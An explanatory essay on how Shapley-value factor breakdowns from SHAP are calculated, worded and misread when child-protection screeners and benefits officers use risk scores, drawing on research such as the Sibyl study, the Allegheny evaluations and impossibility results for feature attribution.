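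The marginal approach fills the blanks with values from real cases. The software picks a case from the comparison group, copies its values and runs the model, then repeats this with many other cases and averages the results. It ignores any correlation between the values it copies and those it keeps, so it may combine a newborn's age with a ten-year-old's history of foster placements. No such child could exist or appear in the training data, so the model's output may mean little. These odd combinations matter for models with interactions, but they do no harm in a logistic regression on the log-odds scale, where only the averages of the copied values affect the result.

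The conditional approach avoids impossible cases by copying values only from cases that resemble this one on the factors it keeps. If it keeps the newborn's age, it fills in the placement history from other newborns. The *shapr* paper favors this approach because the marginal one can mislead when factors are closely related. But the conditional approach can credit a factor that the model never uses.

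Suppose a benefits agency's fraud model uses only one factor, whether a claimant has recently moved. It gives a risk of 30% to those who have and 10% to those who haven't. Half of all claimants have moved, and half of all claimants have changed bank account, which the model doesn't use. Of those who changed account, 80% have moved, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The table shows the model's average output for a claimant who has done both, depending on which of the two facts are known.

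| What the model "knows" | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| The claimant moved | 30% | 30% |
| The claimant changed account | 20% | 26% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the marginal version, learning about the bank account changes nothing, so the move gets all 10 points and the account gets none. In the conditional version, a changed account makes a move more likely, which raises the average to 26%. The account therefore adds 6 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, for an average of +3. The move adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of +7. A fraud reviewer would then see "changed bank account: +3" in the breakdown, even though the model doesn't use bank account data.

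As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out, this doesn't break the rule that a factor that makes no difference gets zero, because the rule is about the function v, not the model itself. In the conditional version, the bank account does change v. In a real-data example from Chen and colleagues, a mortality model did not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

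Duplicate fields make this worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that under the conditional approach, two factors carrying the same information should get the same contribution. If the agency's database held two more copies of the "recently moved" field and the designer included them, the 10 points would split three ways. A move's apparent importance would then depend on how many columns recorded it.

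Researchers still disagree about which version is better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* sets out the common view that the marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data". Chen and colleagues recommend both, for different purposes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional version but acknowledges that this version can credit a factor the model never uses.

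The marginal version seems the better default for a breakdown that caseworkers will read. They want to know what moved this score, and a list that includes a factor the model doesn't use would mislead them. This could happen in practice with lasso regressions like Douglas County's, because a conditional breakdown could give credit to some of the factors they drop. Sarpong and Commey also recommend the marginal version as the default for tree-based models of ordinary records. The conditional version is more useful to an auditor. If developers have removed race from a model, an auditor may want to know how much of the same information the remaining factors carry, and spreading credit across correlated factors can reveal this.

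The conditional version is also harder to calculate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Few people in any dataset have exactly that height, so the software has to rely on near matches or on a second model that predicts the missing values. That second model can also be wrong, and it is hard to check.

There are other versions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* and found that the choice of version affected how clear and confident reviewers of risk cases felt, but not how accurate they were.

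### How SHAP calculates the values

The full formula quickly becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors form more than a million sets, and for 460 factors the number of sets has 139 digits. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, avoids most of this work. SHAP is also the name of the free software package that many developers use.

The method depends on the model. For models that add up weighted factors, SHAP by default multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the factor's value and its average, as in the table for the invented child. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact marginal values without trying every set of factors. For any other model, KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of sets, then fits a weighted regression to the results. The coefficients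 of that regression are the estimated contributions.

Because KernelSHAP relies on random samples, two runs on the same case can give slightly different breakdowns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also traces differences to the background data that fills in absent factors and to retraining the model. More samples reduce the random error but take longer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of KernelSHAP approached the correct values fastest for models with 10 and 79 factors. With 280 factors, methods that took more samples for the factors whose effects varied most did better. TreeSHAP has no sampling error once the designer has fixed the comparison group.

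For most designers, the software's defaults matter more than its mathematics. SHAP's documentation for tree models suggests using 100 to 1,000 cases as background data. Since version 0.47, SHAP has by default calculated marginal values if the developer supplies these cases. Without them, it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch, which roughly approximates the conditional values, so leaving out the background data changes the kind of contribution the developer gets.

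The units also vary. By default, the software explains models from XGBoost, a package for building tree models, in log-odds, but it explains random forests from scikit-learn, another package, in probabilities. Developers can get probabilities for an XGBoost model, but only with the marginal method. An agency that replaces one model with another could therefore change the units on the screen without meaning to.

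The software can check that the baseline and contributions add up to the model's output. For tree models, it currently checks only the raw output, so a designer who shows probabilities should check that sum separately. The check is good at catching a missing factor or mixed-up units, but it can't catch a poor choice of comparison group, because the contributions add up whichever group is used. For example, past referrals could contribute −0.6 with one group and +0.57 with another, and both breakdowns would pass.

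### Adding contributions together

Since the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, a designer can combine several of them into one line without changing the total. In the invented child's breakdown, the court cases (+0.7) and foster care (−0.4) could become one line of +0.3.

Adding contributions together is especially useful when a model stores one fact in several columns. Developers often split age into yes-or-no factors, one for each age band. Suppose that "aged one to three" has a coefficient of 0.5 and applies to a fifth of referred children. An infant then gets 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1 for not being in that band and +0.9 for being under one. Two lines about age that point in opposite directions would puzzle most readers, so it is clearer to show their sum, "age: +0.8". Zytek and colleagues added up such contributions in their tool after users found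 the separate ones confusing. Software from Seldon has a setting that does the same for any factor stored across several columns.

Combining factors into one line simplifies a breakdown but can hide large contributions that nearly cancel out. A group worth +0.1 might contain two minor factors, or it might contain one factor worth +0.8 and another worth −0.7, which a caseworker would want to know about.

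Whether the designer combines factors before or after calculating contributions also affects the results. For example, a patient's risk might rise by 30 points only if three readings are all abnormal. Each reading gets 10 points, so two of them added together get 20. If the designer instead treats those two as one factor from the start, the 30 points are split between two factors, and each gets 15. Adding contributions afterwards keeps the combined line consistent with the detailed list, which helps if staff can click through from one to the other. Combining factors first makes more sense when the parts have no separate meaning. SHAP can also group correlated factors before dividing the credit, which produces different numbers again, known as Owen values.

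### What the designer should record

If someone questions a decision months later, the agency will need to explain the breakdown that staff saw when they made it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish factor contributions. It includes technical tests that a caseworker's manager will never need, but an agency should be able to fill in at least the following, shown for an invented tree-based model.

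| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Chance of removal within two years, in percentage points |
| Comparison group | 1,000 referrals picked at random from the county's 2025 referrals, with the list saved |
| Method | Marginal Shapley values from TreeSHAP, with age bands added together afterwards |
| Software | SHAP 0.52.0, plus the versions of the model and of the package that runs it |

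If the method uses random samples, the record should also include the number of samples and the random seed, a number that lets the developer repeat the same draws.

The comparison group needs a precise definition. "Referred children" could mean last year's referrals or those used to build the model, and the averages may differ. The software may also use only some of the cases it receives. SHAP version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a log message for when this happens (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026).

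The version number matters because an update can change the contributions even when the model stays the same. In March 2025, version 0.47.1 fixed a fault that produced incorrect values for tree models when data were missing and developers used newer versions of scikit-learn. Missing data are common in agency records, so breakdowns from before and after the fix might not match. An agency that keeps only the score and recalculates the breakdown after a complaint may produce a list the caseworker never saw. Saving the original breakdown with the case is safer.

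## What a contribution leaves out

A developer can calculate every contribution correctly and still give a caseworker a list that leads to the wrong decision. Some of the problems that cause this affect every risk model, including the simplest logistic regression, while others arise only with more complex models.

### Changing a factor may not change the outcome

Suppose a family's breakdown includes the line "missed four clinic appointments: +5". A caseworker concludes that the child will be safer if the family gets to the clinic, and arranges lifts. The parents attend every appointment, the next score is lower, and the worker closes the case. But they had missed the earlier appointments because the mother was severely depressed. Nobody has treated her depression, so the child is in as much danger as before.

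The worker treated a contribution as a cause. A risk model gives weight to missed appointments if they tended to accompany the outcome in past cases, whether missing appointments harmed children or depression led to both the missed appointments and the harm. A contribution shows how far a factor moved the estimate, but the worker needed to know what would happen to the child if the factor changed. Calculating contributions differently wouldn't show this, because the model can't distinguish between the two possibilities. The agency would need other evidence, such as a trial in which only some families got lifts to appointments.

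Readers can make the same mistake with risk-decreasing factors. If "attends a parenting class" contributes −3, a manager might send every high-scoring family to the class. The class may help, or the parents who signed up may already have been coping better.

### A faithful breakdown of a wrong score

A faithful breakdown describes the model accurately, but the model may still be wrong about the family. If a county's software has merged the records of two men with the same name, a breakdown might show "father named in three earlier referrals: +6". This correctly describes how the model reached its score, but a screener who accepts it will investigate a family because of another man's history.

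Someone who knows the father could catch that error. It is harder to notice when a pattern that holds for most families doesn't hold for this one. If children who move often are more likely to enter foster care, the model will add points for three moves in two years, even when the army ordered all three. The records and the contribution are correct, but the score is still too high. The screener can notice this from the breakdown, but only if they ask why the family moved instead of taking the line as evidence of instability.

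### Information the model never had

A teacher reports a hand-shaped bruise on a six-year-old's back. The family's score is 2, and the breakdown lists three factors that lower it: no earlier referrals, no court cases and no time in foster care. All three are correct, but none concerns the bruise, and the team screens the report out.

In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the developers could not have included the bruise, because the county does not upload the text of new referrals to the state's servers. A breakdown does not show that such information is missing, and it looks like a complete account of the case because its contributions add up exactly. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Allegheny County introduced its score to help when the caller's information is incomplete or inconclusive, which does not justify letting a low score outweigh a clear account of an injury.

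Models also differ in what they leave out. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) used Allegheny hotline data that included the type of allegation and the call workers' own ratings of risk and danger. A screener who moves from one county to another may therefore misunderstand what the score covers.

Even a worker who knows what is missing can't tell how much to adjust for it. A model with no information about a parent's current drug use may still account for part of that risk through arrests and hospital visits. If a team learns about the drug use and adds its full weight to the score, the team counts some of the risk twice and may investigate a family it should have left alone.

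### Outcomes that the agency helped to produce

Risk models learn from recorded outcomes, many of which depend on an agency's own decisions. Suppose courts have removed children more readily from families in temporary housing than from other families where the danger was the same. A model that predicts removal will then correctly give temporary housing a positive contribution. A screener who sees "temporary housing: +4" may take it as a sign of abuse and open an investigation into a family that mainly needs a flat. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that tools such as Allegheny's have in this way come to incorporate close surveillance of families and arbitrary decisions about them.

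Past decisions can also make a dangerous factor look safe. If an investigation leads to help that works, the family may never come back to the agency's attention, and its record will resemble that of a family that was never at risk. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

| | Recent overdose in the home | No recent overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Would be referred again if nobody investigated | 60% | 20% |
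| Would be referred again after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Share of families investigated | 90% | 30% |
| Referred again, according to the records | 15% | 17% |

The 15% is the average across the 90% of families with a 10% risk and the 10% with a 60% risk. A model that learns from these records will treat an overdose as slightly lowering risk. If a screener sees this in the breakdown and screens the family out, the family loses the help that kept the figure low, and its risk becomes 60%.

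Coston and colleagues tested for this problem using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. They built two models to predict whether a family would be referred again within six months. They trained the standard model on all the calls and the other, which they call counterfactual, only on calls that staff had screened out. The counterfactual model therefore estimated the risk if nobody investigates, which is closer to what a screener needs to know.

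They then checked how well each model identified the investigated children who were later placed in foster care or elsewhere. With about half of all calls screened in, as was usual at the time, the standard model would have screened in just over half of these children, and the counterfactual model 73%. Given one case that ended in placement and one that did not, the counterfactual model gave the placed child the higher score 62% of the time. The standard model did so 48% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Yet when Coston and colleagues compared both models with the recorded outcomes, as developers usually do, the standard model looked better.

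These figures don't measure the tool that Allegheny staff use, which predicts removal, not re-referral. The counterfactual model also relies on the untestable assumption that the data include everything that affected both the screening decision and the later risk. If screeners screened some families in because of something alarming in a caller's voice that they never recorded, the screened-out families would be safer than they look in the data. Placement is also itself an agency decision. Still, the standard model's failure was large, and a faithful breakdown would have explained its misleadingly low scores without showing that they were wrong.

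The problem extends beyond child protection. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) examines models that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Defendants in jail have little chance to miss a hearing, so developers have to decide how to treat their cases. This decision affected the results at least as much as the choice of model did, and it changed what the models relied on. The breakdown a judge reads therefore partly reflects a developer's guess about how detained people would have behaved if released.

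### Uncertainty in the score and in the reasons

Suppose a fraud model gives one claimant +9 for living in a hostel and another +9 for an undeclared second job. The first figure is based on 11 earlier claimants in hostels, four of whom committed fraud, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 69%. The second is based on 11,000 claimants, 4,000 of whom committed fraud, which puts the rate within about one percentage point of 36%. The breakdown shows +9 for both, so an officer could stop the first claimant's payments without knowing that the figure is based on 11 cases.

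The score itself is uncertain, because models with similar accuracy can make different predictions for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to reduce these conflicts, such as finding groups of similar cases where two models disagree and correcting the biased predictions. Unless an agency does something like this, a claimant's score depends partly on which of several good models the agency happened to choose.

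Random sampling can also change the reasons a breakdown gives. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran SHAP five times on the same model and case. For a neural network that used data on 45,000 borrowers, the top factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better way of choosing the background cases reduced this to 32%. For the same kind of network on two smaller datasets, the top factor stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. Breakdowns could be unstable even for near-certain predictions.

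Developers can calculate a range for a contribution instead of a single figure. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate ranges that should, with high probability, include the explanation a perfect model of the data would give. A caseworker who saw "+9, but possibly −2 to +20" would probably give the line less weight than one who saw only "+9".

### Factors that stand in for protected characteristics

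A benefits agency removes nationality from its fraud model but keeps "shares an address with unrelated adults" and "has children living abroad". Most claimants with both factors are immigrants. When one of them complains of discrimination, a manager checks the breakdown, finds two ordinary-looking factors and no mention of nationality, and rejects the complaint.

A single breakdown couldn't show the manager whether the model treats immigrants unfairly. To find out, the agency has to compare scores and mistakes across many immigrants and non-immigrants. A factor linked to a protected group may also be a useful sign of fraud, so the link alone doesn't prove that the model is unfair. A model may still be unfair if its list of factors leaves out race and nationality. Douglas County's developers, for example, removed factors related to race but kept hundreds about public benefits and earlier contact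 with child protection, which may differ by race.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a study which found that the Allegheny tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding some of them. This is compatible with Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that racial gaps in screening narrowed after the tool was introduced, because they measured the combined effect of the tool and the staff.

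### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

With a complex model, a breakdown may not even show whether the score would go up or down if one factor were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who has only the contributions cannot count on predicting this better than by guessing. The theorem applies to SHAP and to any other method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, and in a model without interactions, each factor must get the contribution it would get if it were the only factor.

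Suppose a model uses only the number of months a family has received benefits. The average score is 12%, and a family with six months scores 20%. The contribution has to be +8 points, since there is no other factor to share the difference. But the score for seven months could be 25% or 15%, and the contribution for six months would be +8 in both cases. The contribution compares the family's score with the average, so it doesn't show how the score would change with another month. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is true with many factors. For any contribution and any pattern of scores close to the case, they can construct a model that has both.

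They state the result in terms of a test. A reader uses the contributions to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the score is rising or that it is falling. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second. Both refer to the least favourable model the reader might face. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

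No way of reading the contributions can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives that same total, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The factor can take a range of values around the case, and the comparison group includes values outside that range. A yes-or-no factor does not qualify.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models are not.

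This result concerns what a reader can rule out. It doesn't show that most breakdowns of neural networks are misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of simple curves, they proved that a contribution's sign gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five datasets of ordinary records and three of images, and tested whether different methods could be used to tell if raising or lowering a factor would increase the model's output. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. Methods that measure the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on the ordinary records.

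The theorem does not apply to a logistic regression, because its log-odds change at the same rate everywhere. For example, the child with two past referrals, compared with an average of four, had a contribution of −0.6. Dividing −0.6 by the difference of −2 gives the coefficient of +0.3, so a third referral would raise the log-odds by exactly 0.3. A screener who does not know to do this division and looks only at the minus sign will conclude that more referrals lower the score.

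The most direct solution for any model is to change the factor and run the model again. Allegheny workers did this when they reran their tool without a particular relative. Each rerun shows only how one change affects the score, so a thorough check takes many. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it could take roughly 20,000 in an example with ten factors. None of these runs would show what would happen to the child.

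The more recent *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some of the predictions that the model might make for other cases. An explanation that only repeated the score would fail this test, although it would be perfectly faithful. SHAP also fails for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can treat each case separately, but it passes if the trees have limited depth. A tree with six levels has at most 64 different outputs, so learning about one case limits what the tree can predict for others. However, many fraud models add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the total can be as complex as one very deep tree.

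Günther and colleagues also consider additive models, which add up a separate function of each factor. For these models, SHAP calculates each factor's contribution exactly, as the function's value for this case minus its average value. But if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, a reader can infer nothing about other cases, even from these exact contributions. In a logistic regression the functions are straight lines, so a screener who learns that being under one adds 0.9 to the log-odds can expect the same for the next infant.

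### When explanation methods disagree

Developers can choose from several methods, which often give different reasons for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, 21 of whom had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

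Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models trained with several datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had rated as high or low risk. For a neural network with only seven factors, the two methods in 10 of the 15 possible pairs sometimes ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was similar or weaker for logistic regression.

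Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the child with two past referrals, a method that measures the slope gives +0.3 and SHAP gives −0.6, and both are right. Versions of SHAP can also differ from each other. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight, and the one that replaced absent factors with zeros ranked factors differently from those that used values from real cases.

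In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists who worked with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A caseworker is in a worse position, seeing only one method's list and no sign that another method's would differ. A dishonest supplier could exploit this, because research reviewed by Günther and colleagues has shown that explanations can conceal a factor's influence.

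### When equally accurate models give different reasons

Even when the same method is used to calculate contributions, the reasons given for a score can depend on the choice of model, because different models can predict about equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It can affect even a logistic regression, especially when two factors usually rise and fall together.

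Suppose nearly every family that receives housing support also receives food support, and for the same number of months. The models below use different coefficients for the two benefits but give almost every family the same score. The contributions are for a family that has received each benefit for four months longer than average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for housing support | 0.15 | −0.05 |
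| Coefficient for food support | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Contribution of housing support | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Contribution of food support | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The developer can't choose between the two models on accuracy. But a caseworker using model A would worry about the family's housing, while one using model B would worry about its food. If the agency retrained its model and moved from A to B, the reasons in the file would reverse while the score stayed the same. Combining the two lines would avoid the conflict here, since their total is +0.4 in both models.

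Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, showed that among linear models that fit the data about equally well, a coefficient has more room to change sign when two factors are more strongly correlated. They also found contradictory Shapley explanations from equally accurate models on three datasets used for risk assessment. On artificial data, they trained 200 neural networks that differed only in their random starting points and kept the best 3%, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks gave very similar predictions but differed in how changing a factor would affect the prediction.

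Later work supports this. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, reports that equally good models often give conflicting contributions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained sets of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Networks that made the same prediction for the same case could rely on different factors. On the datasets without images, changing the random starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top factors. The data included handwritten digits and spoken letters but no casework, so the study is weak evidence of how often caseworkers would see such disagreement.

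In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, when the dataset had fewer than 1,000 records, retraining the model generally changed the breakdown more than rerunning SHAP did. With about 45,000 records, rerunning SHAP made more difference. A small agency that builds its own model therefore has more reason to worry about retraining, even if it uses an exact method to calculate the contributions.

### How much of this applies to a simple model

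Defenders of factor breakdowns can reply that several of these problems are misuse. SHAP is not designed to identify causes, and a worker who reads a contribution as advice about what to change is misusing it. The defenders' technical case is also strong when the model is additive. Once the designer has fixed the baseline and the scale, each contribution in a logistic regression is exact, with no sampling error, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply. An agency can therefore avoid many of these problems by choosing a logistic regression over a neural network.

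The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) accepts that SHAP provably does the right thing for simple additive models, but denies that this comes close to solving the problem of explanation. A statistician may have little need for SHAP with a logistic regression, because they can read the coefficients directly. But a screener with five minutes and 460 factors needs something shorter, so exact contributions are still useful to the people who decide cases.

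The argument about misuse is less convincing. An agency that gives these lists to busy staff without statistical training can expect some of them to mistake a contribution for a cause or a short list for a complete one. Clear wording and training may reduce those mistakes. The model will still lack information about a bruise, but wording and training can remind a team of that.

The remaining problems arise even when everyone reads the list correctly. Merged records, too few past cases, factors that stand in for nationality and correlated factors that could swap signs all affect a logistic regression with a fixed baseline. So does the choice of outcome. If courts have been quicker to remove children who live in temporary housing, an additive model that predicts removal will still add points for that housing, and the breakdown will report those points exactly. To change them, the agency would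 have to change what the model predicts or the data it learns from.

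## Choosing, wording and arranging the factors

A designer has to turn several hundred calculated contributions into something a screener can use in five minutes. The designer decides which factors to show, how to word them and what order to put them in. These choices don't change the score, but they affect what a reader notices, and a bad one can make a correct breakdown look absurd. Sibyl, the tool that Zytek and colleagues built with child-protection screeners in Colorado, is the most closely documented attempt to make these choices with the people who would read the breakdown.

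### The Sibyl project

The project took about a year, starting in December 2019, and involved 19 screeners and supervisors. Their county was introducing a score from 1 to 20, based on a lasso regression with 461 factors. After watching teams decide cases without the score, the researchers gave each of three teams the score alone for seven to nine past referrals. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

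The researchers then asked the screeners what else they would like to see, drafted five screens and collected comments on each.

| Screen | What it contained | What screeners thought of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | A factor breakdown, with a bar for each contribution | The most interesting of the five, but they wanted risk and protective factors side by side |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changed up to four factors | Useful for supervisors reviewing decisions, but staff might take it as advice about what to change in a family |
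| Similar cases | The histories of past children with similar records | Could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies |
| Factor importance | The factors that matter most across all cases | Easy to follow, but too much to read during a decision and better suited to training |
| Factor distributions | The records of past children with a given score, and how many of them were removed from home | Also too much during a decision, but useful for training and for finding gaps in services |

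Zytek and colleagues dropped the similar cases screen and tested the other four in two studies. The first had 12 participants, all data scientists or social scientists, and was meant to catch basic problems without using up the screeners' time. The second had 13 screeners. Participants in both studies watched a short training video and then worked through up to seven cases. For each, they read a real caller's account with the names changed, looked at the score and the screens, and decided whether to screen the family in. They then answered questions, including which screens had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses, and the data scientists and social scientists completed 75.

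| Screen | Screeners who found it helpful (% of analyses) | Non-experts who found it helpful (% of analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details (the factor breakdown) | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Factor distributions | 20.5 | 8.0 |
| Sandbox | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Factor importance | 0 | 0 |

### What the ratings can support

The breakdown was clearly the most popular screen, but it had the advantage of opening first, and screeners had little time to look at the others. The sandbox's low rating is still informative, because screeners had asked in the interviews for a way to see how changes would affect the score but rarely found it helpful once they had it.

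The ratings don't show that the breakdown improved anyone's decisions. Participants judged its helpfulness themselves, and there was no right answer to compare their decisions with, so a screener could have found the breakdown helpful and made a worse decision because of it. To protect families' privacy, the researchers used software to generate artificial factor values that resembled the county's records. The values did not come from the family in the caller's account, and one screener complained that they didn't match the account.

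The non-experts give another reason for caution. They knew little about child protection but rated the breakdown as helpful almost as often as the screeners did. They reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One, who could not follow a case description, decided to "completely defer to the model". A high rating may therefore mean only that people found the breakdown easy to read.

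Screeners did not always have good reasons for trusting a score. The most common reason, given in 10 of the 56 comments, was that the score agreed with what the screener already thought.

Most of Sibyl's improvements came after these studies, in response to the screeners' complaints. The screen that 91.8% of analyses marked as helpful still listed hundreds of factors and described many of them as "true" or "false". Zewe (2021) reported in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* that the team planned to measure the tool's effects on decisions in real cases before deploying it. Zytek's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), still listed a formal evaluation in deployment as future work.

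The complaints are more useful to a designer than the ratings. Zytek found that asking staff what information they wanted was often unhelpful, because people who don't know the technology can't easily imagine what it could offer. Asking for comments on a proposal was little better, since people tended to say they liked it. Some problems with Sibyl's factors became apparent only when screeners had to use the tool to decide cases.

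### Choosing which factors get a line

One screener wrote, "Too many factors listed." Most of those factors had little or no effect on the score. The designer can permanently delete any factor with a coefficient of zero, but should hide other factors only in the cases where they make little difference. An active court case, for example, might hardly affect one child's score and be the main reason for another's.

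Sibyl's revised screen lists the ten factors with the largest contributions and has a button to show the rest. The full list has a search box and a filter for categories such as demographics and referral history. Ten is a reasonable number for a team that has a few minutes, but Zytek and colleagues did not compare it with five or twenty.

Always listing ten factors creates clutter when two of them account for nearly all of a score. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to people without technical training, a few participants suggested hiding every factor below a cut-off. A designer could combine the two rules by listing every factor that moves the estimate by at least one percentage point, up to ten. Participants also suggested showing only the ranking at first, with the size of each contribution available on request. That would save space, but a top factor worth +8 would look the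 same as a top factor worth +1.

### Merging factors that overlap

Sibyl's model had one factor for a child's age in years and several for age bands, such as "less than 1 year old". On the original screen, an age band could have a large contribution while age in years had almost none, which looked contradictory. Zytek and colleagues therefore merged the age bands into a single line.

Even the final screen in Zytek's thesis lists both the child's age range ("<1 year") and the child's age ("0"). The two are separate columns in the data, but a screener would see the same fact twice. A designer who merges only the columns that the software split will miss overlaps like this, so someone also has to check the list for lines that mean the same thing.

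Software can do much of the routine work. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that merges split categories and converts rescaled numbers back to their original units. For example, if a house-price model stored a neighbourhood's median income as 1.23, Pyreal would display it as $34,231.

Merging factors can also hide details that matter to a decision. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, suggest replacing separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals with one total. This shortens the list, but a team considering a new report of sexual abuse would want to know whether the earlier reports were also about sexual abuse. If the parts of a merged line could affect the decision, staff should be able to expand the line to see them.

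Zytek also warns that a developer could hide a model's use of race by merging it into a broad line such as "socioeconomic factors". Someone tidying a long list could do the same without any bad intent. The safest rule is never to merge a protected characteristic with anything else. Category labels are less risky because each factor keeps its own line. When Zytek set up child-welfare screening again in a later version of Sibyl, she sorted the factors into 13 labelled categories.

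### Wording the lines

A factor can be in plain English and still confuse the people who have to use it. In their 2022 paper, Zytek and colleagues distinguish four qualities that a factor may need:

- **Readable:** it contains no unfamiliar codes. "M_miss_DOB" fails this test.
- **Human-worded:** it uses the phrasing that staff would use. "Child has siblings: false" is readable, but nobody talks like that.
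- **Understandable:** it refers to something in the real world that staff can reason about. Age qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity usually doesn't.
- **Meaningful:** staff can see why it might be related to the outcome. Some screeners could not see why food aid should matter, for example.

Better wording can fix the first two problems and sometimes the third. The original wordings in the first four rows of the table below come from Zytek and colleagues' work, and the last two rows are invented.

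| Before | After |
|---|---|
| M_miss_DOB | Mother's date of birth is not on record |
| Child has siblings: false | No siblings on record |
| Gender is male: true | Gender: male |
| Count of parents on the referral who are female: 2 | The referral lists two female parents |
| Past referrals: 2 | Two earlier referrals (average for referred children: four) |
| Months on benefits, standardised: −0.8 | On benefits for two of the past 12 months (average: six) |

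Anyone replacing "true" and "false" with plain statements has to find out what "false" means in the data. One screener found the original terms "hard to interpret" and asked for statements such as "no perpetrator named". For the later version of Sibyl, Zytek wrote the negative statements by hand. Sibyl's revised wording was "child does not have siblings", but an agency's database may only show that nobody has recorded any. If the caller mentions a brother, "no siblings on record" is still correct, and the team can see that the record is incomplete.

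The breakdown should also show which values the software has filled in. If a parent's age is missing and the model uses the average, the line should say "age not recorded" instead of giving the average as if it were the parent's actual age. Zytek and colleagues found that satellite operators were confused by charts that did not separate real readings from filled-in ones.

Some wordings can't be improved without asking the people who prepared the data. One line on Sibyl's final screen gives the number of "prior referrals for parent" that included emotional abuse. A screener can't tell whether the parent was accused of the abuse or was the child in those referrals, perhaps twenty years ago. Either could be relevant, but a team would respond to them very differently.

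Staff also need to know who or what each line describes. The Pyreal study, whose participants included people who worked in property, used a house-price model that described whole blocks of houses. One participant could not understand why a house would have 190 bedrooms, even though the instructions had said the figures were for blocks. In child protection, "under one year old" could puzzle a team discussing a report about a nine-year-old if the score comes from a younger sibling. The top of the breakdown should name the child it describes.

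The words for the contributions matter too. To a developer, a "positive" contribution is one that raises the score, but a higher risk of removal is bad news for a family. Zytek and colleagues therefore avoided "positive" and "negative". They used red bars pointing right for factors that raised the score and blue bars pointing left for those that lowered it, along with up and down arrows. The arrows and the bars' directions also help readers who can't easily tell the colours apart. They also replaced "feature" with "factor", which the screeners already used.

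### Who should judge the wording

Developers are poor judges of which wording will suit staff. In the Pyreal study, 94 people recruited online saw charts explaining predictions about house prices and students' results. The charts for one topic showed the factors as the model stored them, and the charts for the other showed them in plain terms. Among participants with no background in property, those with little experience of data rated the plain charts 3.06 out of 5 for usefulness and the others 2.40. Those with more experience rated the charts in the model's format higher, at 3.01 compared with 2.73 for the plain ones.

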